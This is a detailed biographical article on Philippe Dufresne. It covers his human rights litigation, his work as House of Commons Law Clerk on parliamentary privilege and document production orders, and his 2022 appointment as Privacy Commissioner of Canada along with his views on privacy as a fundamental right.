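# Philippe Dufresne: legal career, appointment and priorities as Privacy Commissioner of Canada

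## Legal training and fifteen years at the Canadian Human Rights Commission

Philippe Dufresne is a Canadian human rights and constitutional lawyer who has been Privacy Commissioner of Canada since 27 June 2022, on a seven-year term. He previously spent about 15 years at the Canadian Human Rights Commission. From 2015 to 2022 he was Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel of the House of Commons, the House's chief legal officer.

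The Privacy Commissioner leads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and investigates how federal institutions and businesses handle personal information. The Commissioner is independent and reports to Parliament, not to the government.

The Privacy Act, in force since 1983, limits what federal government institutions may do with personal information and lets people ask to see what an institution holds about them.

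PIPEDA, short for the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is the federal privacy law for the private sector.

The Canadian Human Rights Commission handles discrimination complaints against federally regulated employers and service providers. It can refer a complaint to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, a separate body that hears evidence and decides the case. The Commission's lawyers can then argue the case there and in higher courts.

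### Training and rise at the Commission

Dufresne grew up in Montreal and earned two law degrees at McGill University, one in civil law, the basis of Quebec's private law, and one in common law, which the other provinces use. He articled (the supervised practice that Canadian graduates complete before joining a bar) at the Montreal offices of the firm McCarthy Tétrault, and became a member of the Quebec and Massachusetts bars. He also belongs to the Ontario bar. He joined the Commission's legal team in 2000 to work on pay equity, harassment and discrimination cases, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2015), the transcript of a hearing at which MPs questioned him about his career. He also spent nearly a year as a legal officer in the foreign affairs department, dealing with international tribunals and criminal courts, according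 to *A pivotal time of change*, a 2022 interview in National Magazine.

By the time he left the Commission, he was its senior general counsel and a director general, and led a branch with 91 employees and a budget of $9 million. The branch included investigators, mediators and auditors as well as lawyers, so he oversaw both complaints and litigation. He was also responsible for the Commission's work under the Privacy Act, the law he now oversees as Privacy Commissioner.

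During this time he also taught part-time at the law faculties of Queen's University and the University of Ottawa, and was president of the constitutional law section of the Canadian Bar Association's Quebec branch. In 2014 he was president of the International Commission of Jurists Canada, which promotes judicial independence. His biography on the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's website omits "Canada" from that organization's name, which makes it the name of the international body.

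When asked about his legal philosophy in 2015, Dufresne told the committee that cases that reach the Supreme Court tend to have no single clear answer. He said he would look first for what Parliament intended, then for the purpose of the whole legal scheme. He added that the law sometimes leaves several options open for policy-makers to choose between. The case that did most to build his reputation was of this kind.

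### The Speaker's chauffeur

*House of Commons v. Vaid* was about parliamentary privilege, the powers and immunities that Parliament and its members need to do their work. For example, nobody can sue an MP for defamation over a speech in the chamber. Courts do not review decisions that privilege covers. Dufresne returned to the subject 15 years after the judgment, when he was the House's lawyer. In *Chagnon v. Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec*, Dufresne and Lithwick (2020) argue that "immunity" is a misleading word for privilege. They write that a legislature is no more exempt from the law than a supreme court is, but that it makes the final decision on what the law requires in matters under privilege.

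The Supreme Court confirmed on 1 May 2026, in *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)*, that Parliament can still narrow the privilege of its own members. Under the statute in that case, members of a national security committee can face criminal penalties for disclosing secrets, even in a speech in the House. In *The Supreme Court preserves parliamentary privilege, and constitutional coherence*, Macfarlane welcomes the ruling, arguing that parliamentarians cannot use privilege against Parliament because it protects the institution from outsiders.

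The question in Vaid was whether parliamentary privilege extended to the people who work for the House. According to the registrar's summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *House of Commons, et al. v. Satnam Vaid, et al*, Satnam Vaid drove three successive Speakers between 1984 and 1994. He lost the job in January 1995, allegedly for refusing new duties. He filed a grievance, and an adjudicator ordered the House to take him back. When he returned that August, he learned that the post now required French, which he did not speak well enough, and he left for language training. In 1997 he asked to start driving again. The Speaker's office replied that it had reorganised and that his position would soon become surplus.

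Vaid then complained to the Commission that the House had discriminated against him because of his race, colour and ethnic or national origin. The Commission sent the complaints to the Tribunal in October 2000. Before the Tribunal could look into them, the House and Gilbert Parent, the Speaker in question, objected that it had no power to do so. They argued that managing employees was an internal affair of the House, and that privilege kept human rights bodies and courts out of it, whatever the merits of the complaints.

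The Commission replied that Parliament could not have meant to deny its own staff the protections it had imposed on every other federal employer. This account of the argument comes from Goldblatt Partners' *Supreme Court* (2005), a summary by the law firm of a lawyer who acted for two unions in the case. The Commission's side won by two votes to one at the Tribunal, then won again in the Federal Court and the Federal Court of Appeal. The House appealed to the Supreme Court.

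Dufresne was writing to the Court for the Commission by January 2003, about three years after he joined it, and that November he informed the Court that he had taken over the file. At the hearing in October 2004, the Attorney General of Canada, who normally sides with the House in litigation, intervened in support of the Commission against it, as did two senators. One of them, Serge Joyal, later wrote in *The Vaid Case and the Protection of Parliamentary Employees* that both interventions were unprecedented and that about 5,000 people worked for Parliament and so had a stake in the case.

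### The necessity test and a split result

Justice Ian Binnie wrote for a unanimous Court in May 2005. Under his test, a court facing a claim of privilege first asks whether legal authority already settles the existence and scope of that privilege, either for Canada's Parliament or for the House of Commons at Westminster, which the Constitution uses as the benchmark. If so, the court stops there, without asking whether the House used the privilege wisely.

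If authority does not settle the matter, the House, as the party claiming the privilege, must prove necessity. It must show that the activity is "so closely and directly connected" with its work of legislating, deliberating and holding the government to account that outside interference would undermine the autonomy it needs to do that work with dignity and efficiency.

The House failed at both steps. Some British authority supported privilege over staff whose jobs bear on the chamber's legislative work, but none covered every employee. The House had also brought no evidence of necessity. Binnie had "no doubt" that privilege attached to relations with some employees, in a passage that Emond Harnden, the House's law firm in the case, quotes at length. But the House had asked for the broadest possible immunity, and the Court had nothing before it from which to define a narrower one.

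The House also relied on a 1935 English case about the unlicensed sale of alcohol on Parliament's premises. Lawyers had long read that case to mean that statutes do not bind Parliament unless they mention it. The Court reversed that presumption. As Joyal explains, statutes now apply to Parliament unless they expressly exclude it, and the Canadian Human Rights Act contains no such exclusion.

The Commission had clearly won up to this point, but it lost the appeal on a question of labour law. Parliament had given its staff their own grievance process in the Parliamentary Employment and Staff Relations Act, and section 2 of that Act excludes other federal statutes that deal with similar matters. The Act covered Vaid's job, and its adjudicators could hear discrimination complaints and order remedies. The Court concluded that Parliament had meant to avoid two parallel routes for the same grievance,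 and that Vaid had to use the labour process. Binnie noted that Vaid was a single employee with a dismissal claim and said that a different dispute might properly belong with the Commission, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Supreme Court says human rights legislation applies to staff on Parliament Hill*.

The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the House's appeal, without costs, according to the formal order in its *Judgments in Appeals* (2005). The Court also answered "No" when asked whether privilege made the Canadian Human Rights Act inapplicable to parliamentary employment, given the broad terms of the question, and left any narrower privilege for a later case.

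Both sides have since counted this as a success. Emond Harnden describes the case as "successfully argued" by one of its partners. The official biographies from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the Prime Minister of Canada state that Dufresne "successfully represented" the Commission before all levels of court, but that phrase covers his cases in general. On Vaid, they claim only that he helped to clarify constitutional principles. This is fair, because the Commission won the constitutional point that mattered to later cases but lost the right to handle Vaid's complaint. Dufresne described both parts of the result to MPs in 2015 and called it "one of those decisions about which all parties were happy". Vaid probably wasn't happy, since he learned almost eight years after complaining that he had complained to the wrong body.

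Joyal also had reservations. He argued that staff who had to use the labour process got weaker protection than other federal employees. A 2003 law allowed adjudicators in the wider public service to award money for pain and suffering and gave the Commission a right to appear before them, but neither provision covered Parliament's own staff. Employees whose jobs did fall under privilege would be even worse off, because they could complain only to the House or the Senate.

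Canadian courts still start from Vaid, though they have read it narrowly on staff matters. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided the case of three security guards at Quebec's National Assembly who had used its surveillance cameras to look into nearby hotel rooms. The Assembly's president dismissed them and claimed that privilege barred their union's grievance. The Court applied the necessity test and let the grievance go ahead. As Dufresne and Lithwick point out, the majority played down Binnie's "no doubt" and made clear that the Court had never recognised a privilege over the management of any employee.

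### Other disputes with the House

The House raised privilege again in a case about Jim Pankiw, an MP from Saskatoon. People had complained under the Canadian Human Rights Act about a householder, the printed newsletter that an MP sends to homes in the constituency. Before the Tribunal had heard any evidence, the Speaker intervened and argued, on much the same grounds as in Vaid, that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction over what Pankiw did as a member of Parliament. The Tribunal heard that argument in March 2005, while the Supreme Court was still considering Vaid.

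Pankiw's case was harder for the Commission in one respect, because an MP's writing to constituents is much closer to the work of a legislature than a chauffeur's job is. It also raised a question of free expression, since the complaint was about what a politician had written. Dufresne made submissions on the case in the Federal Court and the Federal Court of Appeal. He also represented the Commission in a dispute over closed captioning of House debates, which involved both parliamentary privilege and the rights of people with disabilities.

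### First Nations child welfare

The largest case of Dufresne's time at the Commission began in February 2007, when the Assembly of First Nations and the First Nations Child and Family Caring Society complained that the federal government was discriminating against 163,000 First Nations children. According to *The Complainant*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, the complaint concerned unequal child welfare services and the government's flawed use of Jordan's Principle, under which a First Nations child should get a public service without waiting for governments to settle who pays.

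The legal question came under section 5 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in the provision of services. A federal department funded child and family services on reserves and in the Yukon, but First Nations agencies or the province or territory delivered them. According to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's eventual decision, the complainants alleged that the funding was inequitable and insufficient, and that it therefore discriminated on the basis of race or national or ethnic origin. They had to connect a federal funding formula to the treatment of children in services that other bodies mostly ran.

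The Commission referred the complaint to the Tribunal in October 2008, and the Tribunal dismissed the complaint on a government motion in March 2011. The Commission joined the complainants as an applicant in the Federal Court to challenge the dismissal, according to a brief from Amnesty International Canada, and the case went back for a full hearing. The hearing took 70 days between February 2013 and October 2014, with more than 25 witnesses and over 500 exhibits, according to the Commission's *CHRC applauds historic decision in the First Nations child welfare case*. By the end, the government had tried eight times without success to have the case thrown out on technical grounds.

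Dufresne was lead counsel for the Commission, and his name comes first of four on the written reply it filed with the Tribunal. His role was limited because the two First Nations organisations that had brought the complaint argued it themselves, while the Commission represented the public interest. He had moved to the House almost a year before the Tribunal ruled for the complainants on 26 January 2016. The Commission thought the ruling could change how Ottawa funded other programmes on reserves.

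A settlement with the federal government followed. Dufresne told MPs in June 2022 that the case had "led to the largest settlement of its kind in Canadian history", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022). The agreement was still before the Tribunal that year. Dufresne's part was the evidence and argument of 2013 and 2014, on which the ruling rested, while others reached the settlement.

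### Equal pay, disability and national security

Dufresne appeared before the Supreme Court 15 times, counting *Vaid*. National Magazine highlights several of the other cases, including *Bell Canada v. Canadian Telephone Employees Association*, which was about whether the Tribunal was independent and impartial enough to give a fair hearing. The right to a fair hearing matters as much to an employer accused of discrimination as to the complainant, and all the Commission's cases depended on the Tribunal process being challenged.

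The Canada Post case concerned pay equity, the principle that women and men should get equal pay for work of equal value. Dufresne had worked on such cases since 2000. He told MPs in 2022 that they ended in huge awards to employees who had suffered discrimination, but that they took a long time and nothing happened until somebody complained. He described the newer Pay Equity Act as more proactive.

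*Moore* concerned the accommodation of people with learning disabilities. The Commission was an intervener, so it could present arguments to the Court without being a party to the dispute. The cover of the First Nations Child and Family Caring Society's *Book of Authorities of the Intervener* lists many other interveners, including the Caring Society itself and several provincial human rights commissions. An intervener has no claim of its own to win or lose, so a word like "successfully" fits poorly. *Whatcott* concerned how far human rights law may restrict freedom of expression.

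The last of these cases involved a conflict between equality and national security. Javed Latif, a Canadian citizen born in Pakistan, had brought a discrimination complaint against Bombardier's aerospace training centre, and Quebec's human rights commission took it to the Supreme Court. Security measures can keep evidence of discrimination out of a complainant's reach. *The Supreme Court of Canada's Decision in CDPJD v. Bombardier*, by the law firm Langlois, explains how the Court's July 2015 ruling clarified how much a complainant must still prove under Quebec's Charter of human rights and freedoms. Dufresne said that year that his approach to such conflicts had always been "Let's not make it an either-or; we want both of those things". A notice in the Court's docket, dated 8 January 2015, lists him to appear at the hearing for the federal Commission. He started work at the House of Commons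 on 9 February.

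## Law Clerk of the House of Commons, 2015 to 2022

The government announced Dufresne's appointment as Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel in January 2015, after the post had been vacant for about a year. He told MPs he had seen a poster for the job and already knew the office from dealing with it in litigation.

The Law Clerk's office does for the House roughly what the Department of Justice does for the government. It gives legal advice to the House, its committees, individual MPs and the Board of Internal Economy, the group of MPs that manages the House's money and staff. It also represents the House in court, drafts the bills that MPs introduce on their own account, and prints all bills as they move through Parliament. By November 2020 it had 35 employees, including 15 lawyers, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #9 for Health in the 43rd Parliament, 2nd session*, a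 transcript of one of Dufresne's committee appearances.

Some of Dufresne's early work drew on his human rights background. When he arrived, MPs were dealing with allegations of harassment among members and between members and staff, and the office was already helping a subcommittee on the subject. Dufresne said the difficulty was applying the usual principles of a harassment-free workplace in a way that worked in Parliament. The office also worked on security on Parliament Hill.

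### Two difficulties with the job

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs questioned Dufresne about the job on 26 February 2015. Members of all three parties present welcomed him but raised two problems with the post.

Craig Scott, a New Democrat and former law professor, pointed out that cabinet appoints the law clerk, who has to advise the legislature. Dufresne compared the position to that of judges, whom the executive also appoints but who belong to the judicial branch. He said his conduct in the job would show whom he served, and that the House's lawyers and the Attorney General had not always agreed in court. They had been on opposite sides in *Vaid*.

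David Christopherson, another New Democrat, objected that the hiring process had shut out the opposition. Dufresne replied that, to his knowledge, he had not met members of the other parties during it. Christopherson wanted all parties to choose the law clerk together, as Ontario's legislature had done for its sergeant-at-arms. The comparison with judges concerns a lawyer's loyalty after the appointment, so it doesn't address Christopherson's objection, which was about who should make the choice.

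Scott also asked what would happen when the interests of the House conflicted with those of an individual member, since the law clerk advises both. Dufresne said that a lawyer would ordinarily have to refuse one of the two clients, but he thought privilege complicated this because members sometimes need autonomy even from the House. He promised to look for a balance and said that his office was still thinking about it. A case already before the courts made that balance hard to find.

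### Boulerice and the House's control of its own money

In 2014 New Democrat MPs filed four applications asking the Federal Court to review decisions of the Board of Internal Economy. The largest application had 66 MPs. The Board had found that some of them had used parliamentary money for mailings that benefited their party. It had also found that they had used their office budgets to supplement the party's research budget, which the rules keep separate. It ordered them to repay the cost of the mailings and about $2.7 million spent from the office budgets. Both New Democrats on the Board voted against these decisions. The MPs called the decisions arbitrary, politically motivated and made in bad faith.

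The law clerk's office represents the House and its Speaker in court, but it also advised the dozens of members on the other side of this dispute. The Board and the Speaker asked the court to dismiss the applications, arguing that privilege covered the decisions. Justice Gagné of the Federal Court refused in *Boulerice v. Attorney General of Canada* (2017). She held that the Board took its powers from an ordinary statute, and that the House had not shown it needed protection from judicial review to function as a legislature.

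The House won at the Federal Court of Appeal in *Board of Internal Economy v. Boulerice* (2019). Chief Justice Noël held that control over members' use of House funds fell within established categories of privilege, including the House's internal affairs and its power to discipline members. Under *Vaid*, the House therefore did not have to prove necessity again. The allegations of bad faith, however serious, made no difference because only Parliament could decide whether anyone had broken its rules.

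The MPs' lawyer said the court had "misunderstood the purpose" of privilege and promised to take the case to the Supreme Court (Burns, 2019, *Federal Appeal Court 'misunderstood the purpose' of parliamentary privilege in expenses case*). The Supreme Court refused to hear it, according to a citation in vLex's *Canada (Board of Internal Economy) v. Boulerice* (2019).

Under the ruling, MPs who lose a vote at the Board, where the governing party may hold a majority, cannot challenge the decision in court. The ruling also settled that a privilege keeps its constitutional status when Parliament writes it into a statute. The second point helped the House in a larger argument over its power to demand documents from the government.

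### The argument for the power to demand documents

A production order is a demand for documents by the House or one of its committees. Dufresne gave his fullest account of the power to make these orders on 4 March 2021, in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2021).

Dufresne's argument starts from the Constitution, whose preamble and section 18, together with section 4 of the Parliament of Canada Act, give the House its privileges. These include the right to hold inquiries and the accompanying power to send for people and papers. He relies on a 2010 ruling by Speaker Peter Milliken, made when the government was withholding documents about detainees in Afghanistan. Milliken described the authority to order documents as a "broad, absolute power that on the surface appears to be without restriction". The only conditions are that the documents exist and are in Canada.

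Dufresne argued that because a constitutional power ranks above an ordinary statute, neither the Privacy Act nor the Access to Information Act, which governs public requests for federal records, limits what a committee can demand. According to Milliken, only an explicit legal provision or a resolution of the House could limit this power. A committee is therefore entitled to everything it orders, except what it agrees to leave out. Officials can argue that something should stay secret, but the committee decides, and the House has the final say.

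Dufresne's position in 2021 can be reconciled with his earlier argument in *Vaid* that a statute did bind the House. The House had failed to establish a privilege in *Vaid*, so no constitutional power prevented the statute from applying. In 2021, Dufresne claimed that the House did have such a power.

Dufresne advised committees to weigh the reasons for secrecy, and perhaps to give them significant weight, before using their full power to demand documents. Cabinet confidentiality, for example, lets ministers speak frankly before they commit to a common position. He also distinguished between showing a document to MPs and publishing it. A committee could read papers in private, use numbered copies and destroy them afterwards, or have his office black out the sensitive parts.

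### The government's reply

The government's lawyers did not accept that committees could override the statutes. Their case is clearest in the House of Commons Special Committee on Canada-China Relations' *Evidence* (2021), from a hearing on 10 May. Iain Stewart, the president of the Public Health Agency of Canada, said that the law obliged public servants to protect confidential information, whoever asked for it. He cited the government's guide for ministers and officials, under which public servants should not disclose such information to committees.

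Michael Chong, a Conservative MP, replied that the guide was not law and that the Privacy Act had an exception for this situation in paragraph 8(2)(c), which permits disclosure to a body "with jurisdiction to compel the production of information". Christian Roy of the Department of Justice answered that the government did not recognise that committees had such jurisdiction. In his view, the separation of powers limited the power to send for records. Officials and ministers had taken this position for at least a decade. When another MP asked whether this position was consistent with Milliken's ruling, Roy said he did not think he could "square the two".

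Stewart added that giving papers to the law clerk was already a disclosure. A government MP had made the same point at the finance committee, in a speech on openparliament.ca. The MP argued that if the Privacy Act forbids a department to release something, the law clerk cannot undo the breach by blacking it out later. The MP also quoted the Conservative government's 2009 objection to a committee's demand for personal information in twelve seconds of audio tape, which shows that governments of both parties had resisted such demands.

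On the Privacy Act, the best evidence against the government came from Daniel Therrien, who oversaw the Act as Privacy Commissioner before Dufresne. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #46 for Health in the 43rd Parliament, 2nd Session*, he appeared before the health committee on 23 June 2021, recognised Parliament's authority to compel documents and said that paragraph 8(2)(c) therefore allowed disclosure to a committee. He suggested that committees ask only for the personal information they clearly needed, and discuss it in private.

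If Therrien was right, officials could obey a committee without breaking the Privacy Act, and nobody had to decide whether the Constitution overrode the Act. But Therrien's reading covered only personal information, so Dufresne still needed the constitutional argument for other secrets, such as those about national security. His main authority for that argument was a Speaker's ruling. *Boulerice* helped only in part because it concerned MPs, and Noël noted that courts examine a privilege more closely when it affects people outside the House, as production orders often do.

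### The WE Charity papers

In 2020 the government chose WE Charity to run the Canada Student Service Grant, a pandemic programme for student volunteers. Opposition MPs attacked the choice because the organisation had paid members of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's family. On 7 July the finance committee ordered the government to produce its records on the grant. Its motion excluded cabinet confidences and national security matters and left "any redactions necessary", including those for personal privacy, to the law clerk's office, according to an extract on openparliament.ca.

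The government produced about 5,000 pages but blacked out parts of them first. In a letter of 18 August, Dufresne told the committee that some of the grounds for the redactions were not in its order. Because his office had not seen the originals, he could not confirm that the redactions complied. He left it to the committee to decide whether it was satisfied.

On 19 November the committee ordered the government to give him the documents with nothing removed except cabinet confidences, so that he could check. The new set arrived five days later, and he reported on it at the hearing of 4 March 2021. The government had relied on five grounds that the order did not allow it to use:

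| Ground | Extent |
|---|---|
| Personal information (the order reserved this for the law clerk) | 4% of pages |
| Weaknesses in government computer systems | 2% of pages |
| Information about third parties | 1% of pages |
| Government consultations and deliberations | about three documents |
| Lawyer-client privilege | one instance |

Redactions for Cabinet confidences, which the order did allow, accounted for another 6%. These figures count every page with any redaction, even a single phone number.

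Dufresne told Pierre Poilievre, a Conservative, that the government had not provided everything the committee asked for. Poilievre concluded that the officials had something to hide. Dufresne told the Liberal Peter Fragiskatos that the government had applied the definitions in the access law correctly, and that he would have made the same redactions if the committee had allowed those grounds. Fragiskatos concluded that the officials had been guided by the law and not by politics.

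Poilievre's strongest point was that the government had withheld about 20 pages as irrelevant, even from Dufresne. Dufresne thought the committee had arguably never asked for irrelevant material, but he agreed that neither motion mentioned irrelevance as a ground for withholding pages and that he could not check pages he had not seen. The rest of the dispute was about who had the right to decide what to withhold. Based on Dufresne's evidence, a committee that accepted the access law's grounds would have received much the same papers.

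### The pandemic documents

On 26 October 2020, the House made a far larger demand for documents, on subjects that included vaccines, protective equipment, rapid testing and border closures (Rana, 2020, *House law clerk to file report with committee on documents*). Dufresne's office had seven days from receiving the documents to remove personal information, national security material and, in the vaccine task force's papers, anything that could interfere with contract negotiations.

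The head of the public service, Ian Shugart, had suggested there could be millions of pages. Dufresne told the health committee that he would put nearly all of his office's resources into the review for those seven days and hire two more lawyers. He estimated that each lawyer could read 300 to 500 pages a day, and that together they could read up to 50,000 pages in a week. He said other legal advice and the drafting of MPs' bills would suffer, except for urgent or essential work.

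The first delivery, on 7 December, was well within that limit, at about 5,000 documents and almost 27,000 pages. The office finished it on time, but the need for translation then held it up. The House's rules require documents in both English and French, and only 59 of these were in both, according to the Office of the Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel's letter of 22 December, *House of Commons' Order of October 26th, 2020* (2020). Shugart thought the law clerk's office was best placed to decide what to translate and in what order. Dufresne replied that the law made translation the government's job, but he sent the papers to the Translation Bureau himself to avoid more delay.

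The same letter explains that the office used the definitions of personal information in the Privacy Act and PIPEDA to decide what to protect, leaving out business contact details. It did so even though Dufresne did not think either law bound the House.

The law clerk's office had received 8,166 documents in six deliveries by 4 June 2021, according to a letter to the Speaker, *House of Commons' Order of October 26, 2020* (Dufresne, 2021). These did not include the vaccine contracts, which the government sent directly to the health committee. The government had already redacted the contracts under the access to information law, although the House had assigned redaction to the law clerk. The office had coped with the volume it received, and the delays came from translation and the government's slow delivery.

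### The Winnipeg laboratory papers

The most serious clash concerned the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. Two of its scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and Keding Cheng, had lost their jobs in January 2021, a year and a half after the laboratory had them escorted out. Qiu had overseen a shipment of Ebola and Henipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2019. Stewart said the shipment was unrelated to the dismissals, but opposition MPs wanted to see the records.

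On 31 March 2021 the committee on Canada-China relations ordered the Public Health Agency to give Dufresne the unredacted documents within 20 days. He would then tell members in private which parts might harm national security or a criminal investigation, so that they could decide what to publish. The agency sent redacted documents. At the May hearing Garnett Genuis, a Conservative MP, proposed asking the House to order the agency to produce the documents if it refused again, because he thought government lawyers might take such an order more seriously.

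The House issued an order, and Stewart refused that too. On 21 June he stood at the bar of the House, the brass rail at the entrance to the chamber, while Speaker Anthony Rota reprimanded him. He was the first person from outside Parliament to face this in more than a century. The House had told him to bring the documents, but he had not. His lawyer wrote that Stewart intended to obey the law, "not to defy Parliament", and that the Canada Evidence Act barred him from disclosing sensitive information, according to CTV News' *Feds ask court to keep documents related to scientists' firing under wraps* (2021).

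The Attorney General then asked the Federal Court to keep the documents secret, arguing that disclosure would harm international relations, national defence or national security. The application named Rota, himself a Liberal MP, as the respondent. Dufresne told the health committee on 23 June that he knew of no earlier court case of this kind over an order for documents.

Speaker Rota promised to fight "tooth and nail" for the House's position that the court had no jurisdiction, and Dufresne confirmed that Rota had instructed him to challenge jurisdiction on the basis of privilege, according to openparliament.ca. Dufresne said the House has exclusive authority where privilege applies. But under *Vaid*, courts decide whether a privilege exists and how far it extends, so the Federal Court would probably have had to rule on the scope of the production power before it could decline the case.

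The House's order ended when Parliament was dissolved on 15 August 2021 for an election, and the government dropped its court application because it no longer served a purpose. The Canadian Press' *Feds drop court quest to keep documents on scientists' firing under wraps* (2021) noted that this left open whether the House can demand any document it wants, regardless of privacy or national security laws.

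Rota later said that a ruling might have been useful. In paNOW's *Commons Speaker reflects on dispute over secret documents on scientists' firing* (2021), he said the government had kept its papers and the House had not given up its claim to them. After the election he rejected a Conservative attempt to revive the order. The Conservatives turned down the government's offer to let a security-cleared committee of MPs from all parties read the documents and have three former judges decide what could become public. The plan resembled the arrangement for the Afghan detainee papers, which Dufresne had cited to committees as a way to examine secrets without publishing them.

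## Appointment in 2022 and the idea of privacy as a fundamental right

Dufresne applied to be Privacy Commissioner on his own initiative, after the government advertised the post on its appointments website. He told senators that he loved being law clerk and that few other jobs could have drawn him away. The commissioner's job combined human rights law with advising Parliament, at a time when the government planned to modernise both federal privacy laws.

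Dufresne described the selection process at his Senate hearing, transcribed in *Privacy Commissioner* (Senate of Canada, 2022). After an initial screening, a panel from several departments, the Prime Minister's Office and academia interviewed him. He then spoke to the minister and took a psychometric assessment, a standardised test of abilities and personality, before cabinet made its decision. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the nomination on 8 June 2022.

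The opposition had more say in this appointment than in the choice of law clerk. Cabinet appoints the Privacy Commissioner. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it must first consult the leaders of the recognised parties in the House and of the groups in the Senate, and both chambers must approve the nominee. The other parties could help block a candidate, but cabinet still decided whom to nominate.

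The House of Commons ethics committee, whose work includes privacy, questioned Dufresne on 13 June and recommended him at the end of the meeting. The Senate heard him for 65 minutes on 14 June and approved the appointment that day. On 16 June the House approved it by 327 votes to 0, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 90* (2022). He started on 27 June.

The government introduced Bill C-27, which proposed a new privacy law for businesses and a separate law on artificial intelligence, on the day of the House vote, 11 days before Dufresne started. Jennifer Stoddart, commissioner from 2003 to 2013, had predicted that the government would hold the bill back until the next commissioner took over, according to Canadian Lawyer's *New federal privacy legislation likely won't come until new commissioner is named*.

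### What Daniel Therrien left behind

Daniel Therrien left office after eight years as commissioner, the last on an extension, without the main reforms he wanted. Bill C-11, the government's first attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, had died when the 2021 election was called. Therrien had disliked the bill because he thought it let companies set the terms of their own accountability.

In *Commissioner Therrien makes final appearance before the Standing Committee*, Therrien (2022) told MPs on 2 June that nobody could realistically consent to every use of their data, and that consent could even legitimise plainly unreasonable uses. His office had found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI was in effect carrying out mass surveillance. The day before the hearing, his office had also published its findings that the coffee chain Tim Hortons tracked customers' locations through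 its app, even when the app was closed. Therrien wanted the power to issue binding orders, impose fines and audit organisations without waiting for a complaint.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was also short of money when Therrien left. From July 2022, foreigners outside Canada could ask to see the personal information that federal institutions held about them. Therrien expected this to bring many more complaints, but the government had given him no new funding. He estimated that a law like C-11 would require roughly double the office's budget, which its *2022-23 Departmental Plan* (2022) put at about $29 million. Temporary funding that ran out in March 2022 had helped the office cut its backlog of old complaints by 91%.

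In a farewell speech to privacy professionals, *The state of privacy as I end my term* (2022), Therrien complained that industry representatives would not even agree there was a problem. He said resistance to change was stronger than he had expected.

### How MPs received the nominee

All four parties on the ethics committee welcomed Dufresne. The Liberal Greg Fergus could not think of a better person for the job, and the Conservative James Bezan praised his integrity before asking about the Winnipeg laboratory documents. René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois said his CV spoke for itself. Matthew Green, a New Democrat, was disappointed only that the House was losing its law clerk. MPs already knew Dufresne as their lawyer, so the unanimous vote probably reflected confidence in him more than agreement about privacy law.

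The doubts came from outside Parliament. A columnist for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2022) called Dufresne bright and capable but noted that he was a career civil servant with no apparent private-sector experience. Critics had said much the same about Therrien in 2014, according to the IAPP's *Harper pick for privacy commissioner may not be the best fit*. Dufresne had trained at a private law firm but had no experience running a business under PIPEDA. He told senators that he had led organisations and had to comply with the law himself, as well as advise others on it.

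### What "fundamental right" adds

Dufresne told both chambers that he saw privacy as a fundamental right, as a support for the public interest and Canadian innovation, and as a source of trust in institutions and the digital economy.

When Green asked why privacy was fundamental, Dufresne cited the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to privacy. He said the Declaration was mainly about protecting people from the state, but that they now needed protection from the market too. He also cited *Dagg*, a 1997 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada linked privacy to physical and moral autonomy and to people's freedom to think and decide for themselves.

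*Dagg* also shows the limits of the idea. Someone had requested the logs that finance department employees signed when they worked weekends, and the department had removed the employees' names. All nine judges agreed that privacy was a fundamental value, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Dagg v. Canada (Minister of Finance), [1997] 2 S.C.R. 403* (2014). Five judges still ordered the department to release the names because they considered working hours information about the job rather than the person.

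The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not list privacy as a right. According to *Privacy and the Charter*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, the drafters deliberately left it out, and the Supreme Court later interpreted the Charter as protecting it. This gave Therrien and Dufresne a reason to want the new statute to recognize the right explicitly.

The main practical difference is the role of consent. Under a regime that relies on consent alone, a company can do almost anything with people's data once they agree. Dufresne told MPs that the law should instead forbid some uses even when people consent, and allow others only if people understand what they are agreeing to and can opt out. A few uses could go ahead without consent, where they clearly benefit the public and asking everyone is impractical.

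That November, he developed this idea in *A vision for privacy* (2022), his first keynote speech as commissioner. He argued that people cannot sign away their human rights in a contract, so a contract should not be the only protection for their privacy. He said organisations should collect only information that is demonstrably necessary and proportionate to their purpose. He also said privacy should prevail if it really conflicts with another interest, though he expected such conflicts to be rare if organisations planned for privacy early. In June he had mostly stressed that people could have both, and had said less about what should happen when the two conflicted.

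The IAPP columnist was not convinced that calling privacy a human right would solve any specific problem. They argued that privacy is too vague to define and matters mainly because it protects other things, such as democracy and dignity. They also argued that adding it to the list of human rights might trivialise rights that the law already defines well.

Dufresne's proposed limits on consent partly answer this, because they would change what companies may do. But Parliament could enact those limits without calling privacy a fundamental right. PIPEDA already went beyond consent to some extent, since the Tim Hortons investigation found both that the company's purposes were inappropriate and that its consent was inadequate. Calling privacy a fundamental right would matter most in close cases, where it would give courts a reason to read the law broadly and put privacy first.

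### The argument from trust

Dufresne argued that strong privacy rules are good for business because they create trust, which draws more people into the digital economy and so helps industry.

To show that trust was low, Dufresne told senators that only 38% of Canadians felt businesses respected their privacy rights. He supported his office's goal of raising this to about 90%. But the 38% was from 2018–19, and the latest figure in the departmental plan he cited was 45%. The figure then fell to 39% in 2022–23, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2022-23 Departmental Results Framework (DRF) and Performance Information Profiles (PIPs) Results* (2024). Trust was clearly low, but PIPEDA was in force throughout, so these surveys cannot show whether a stronger law would raise it.

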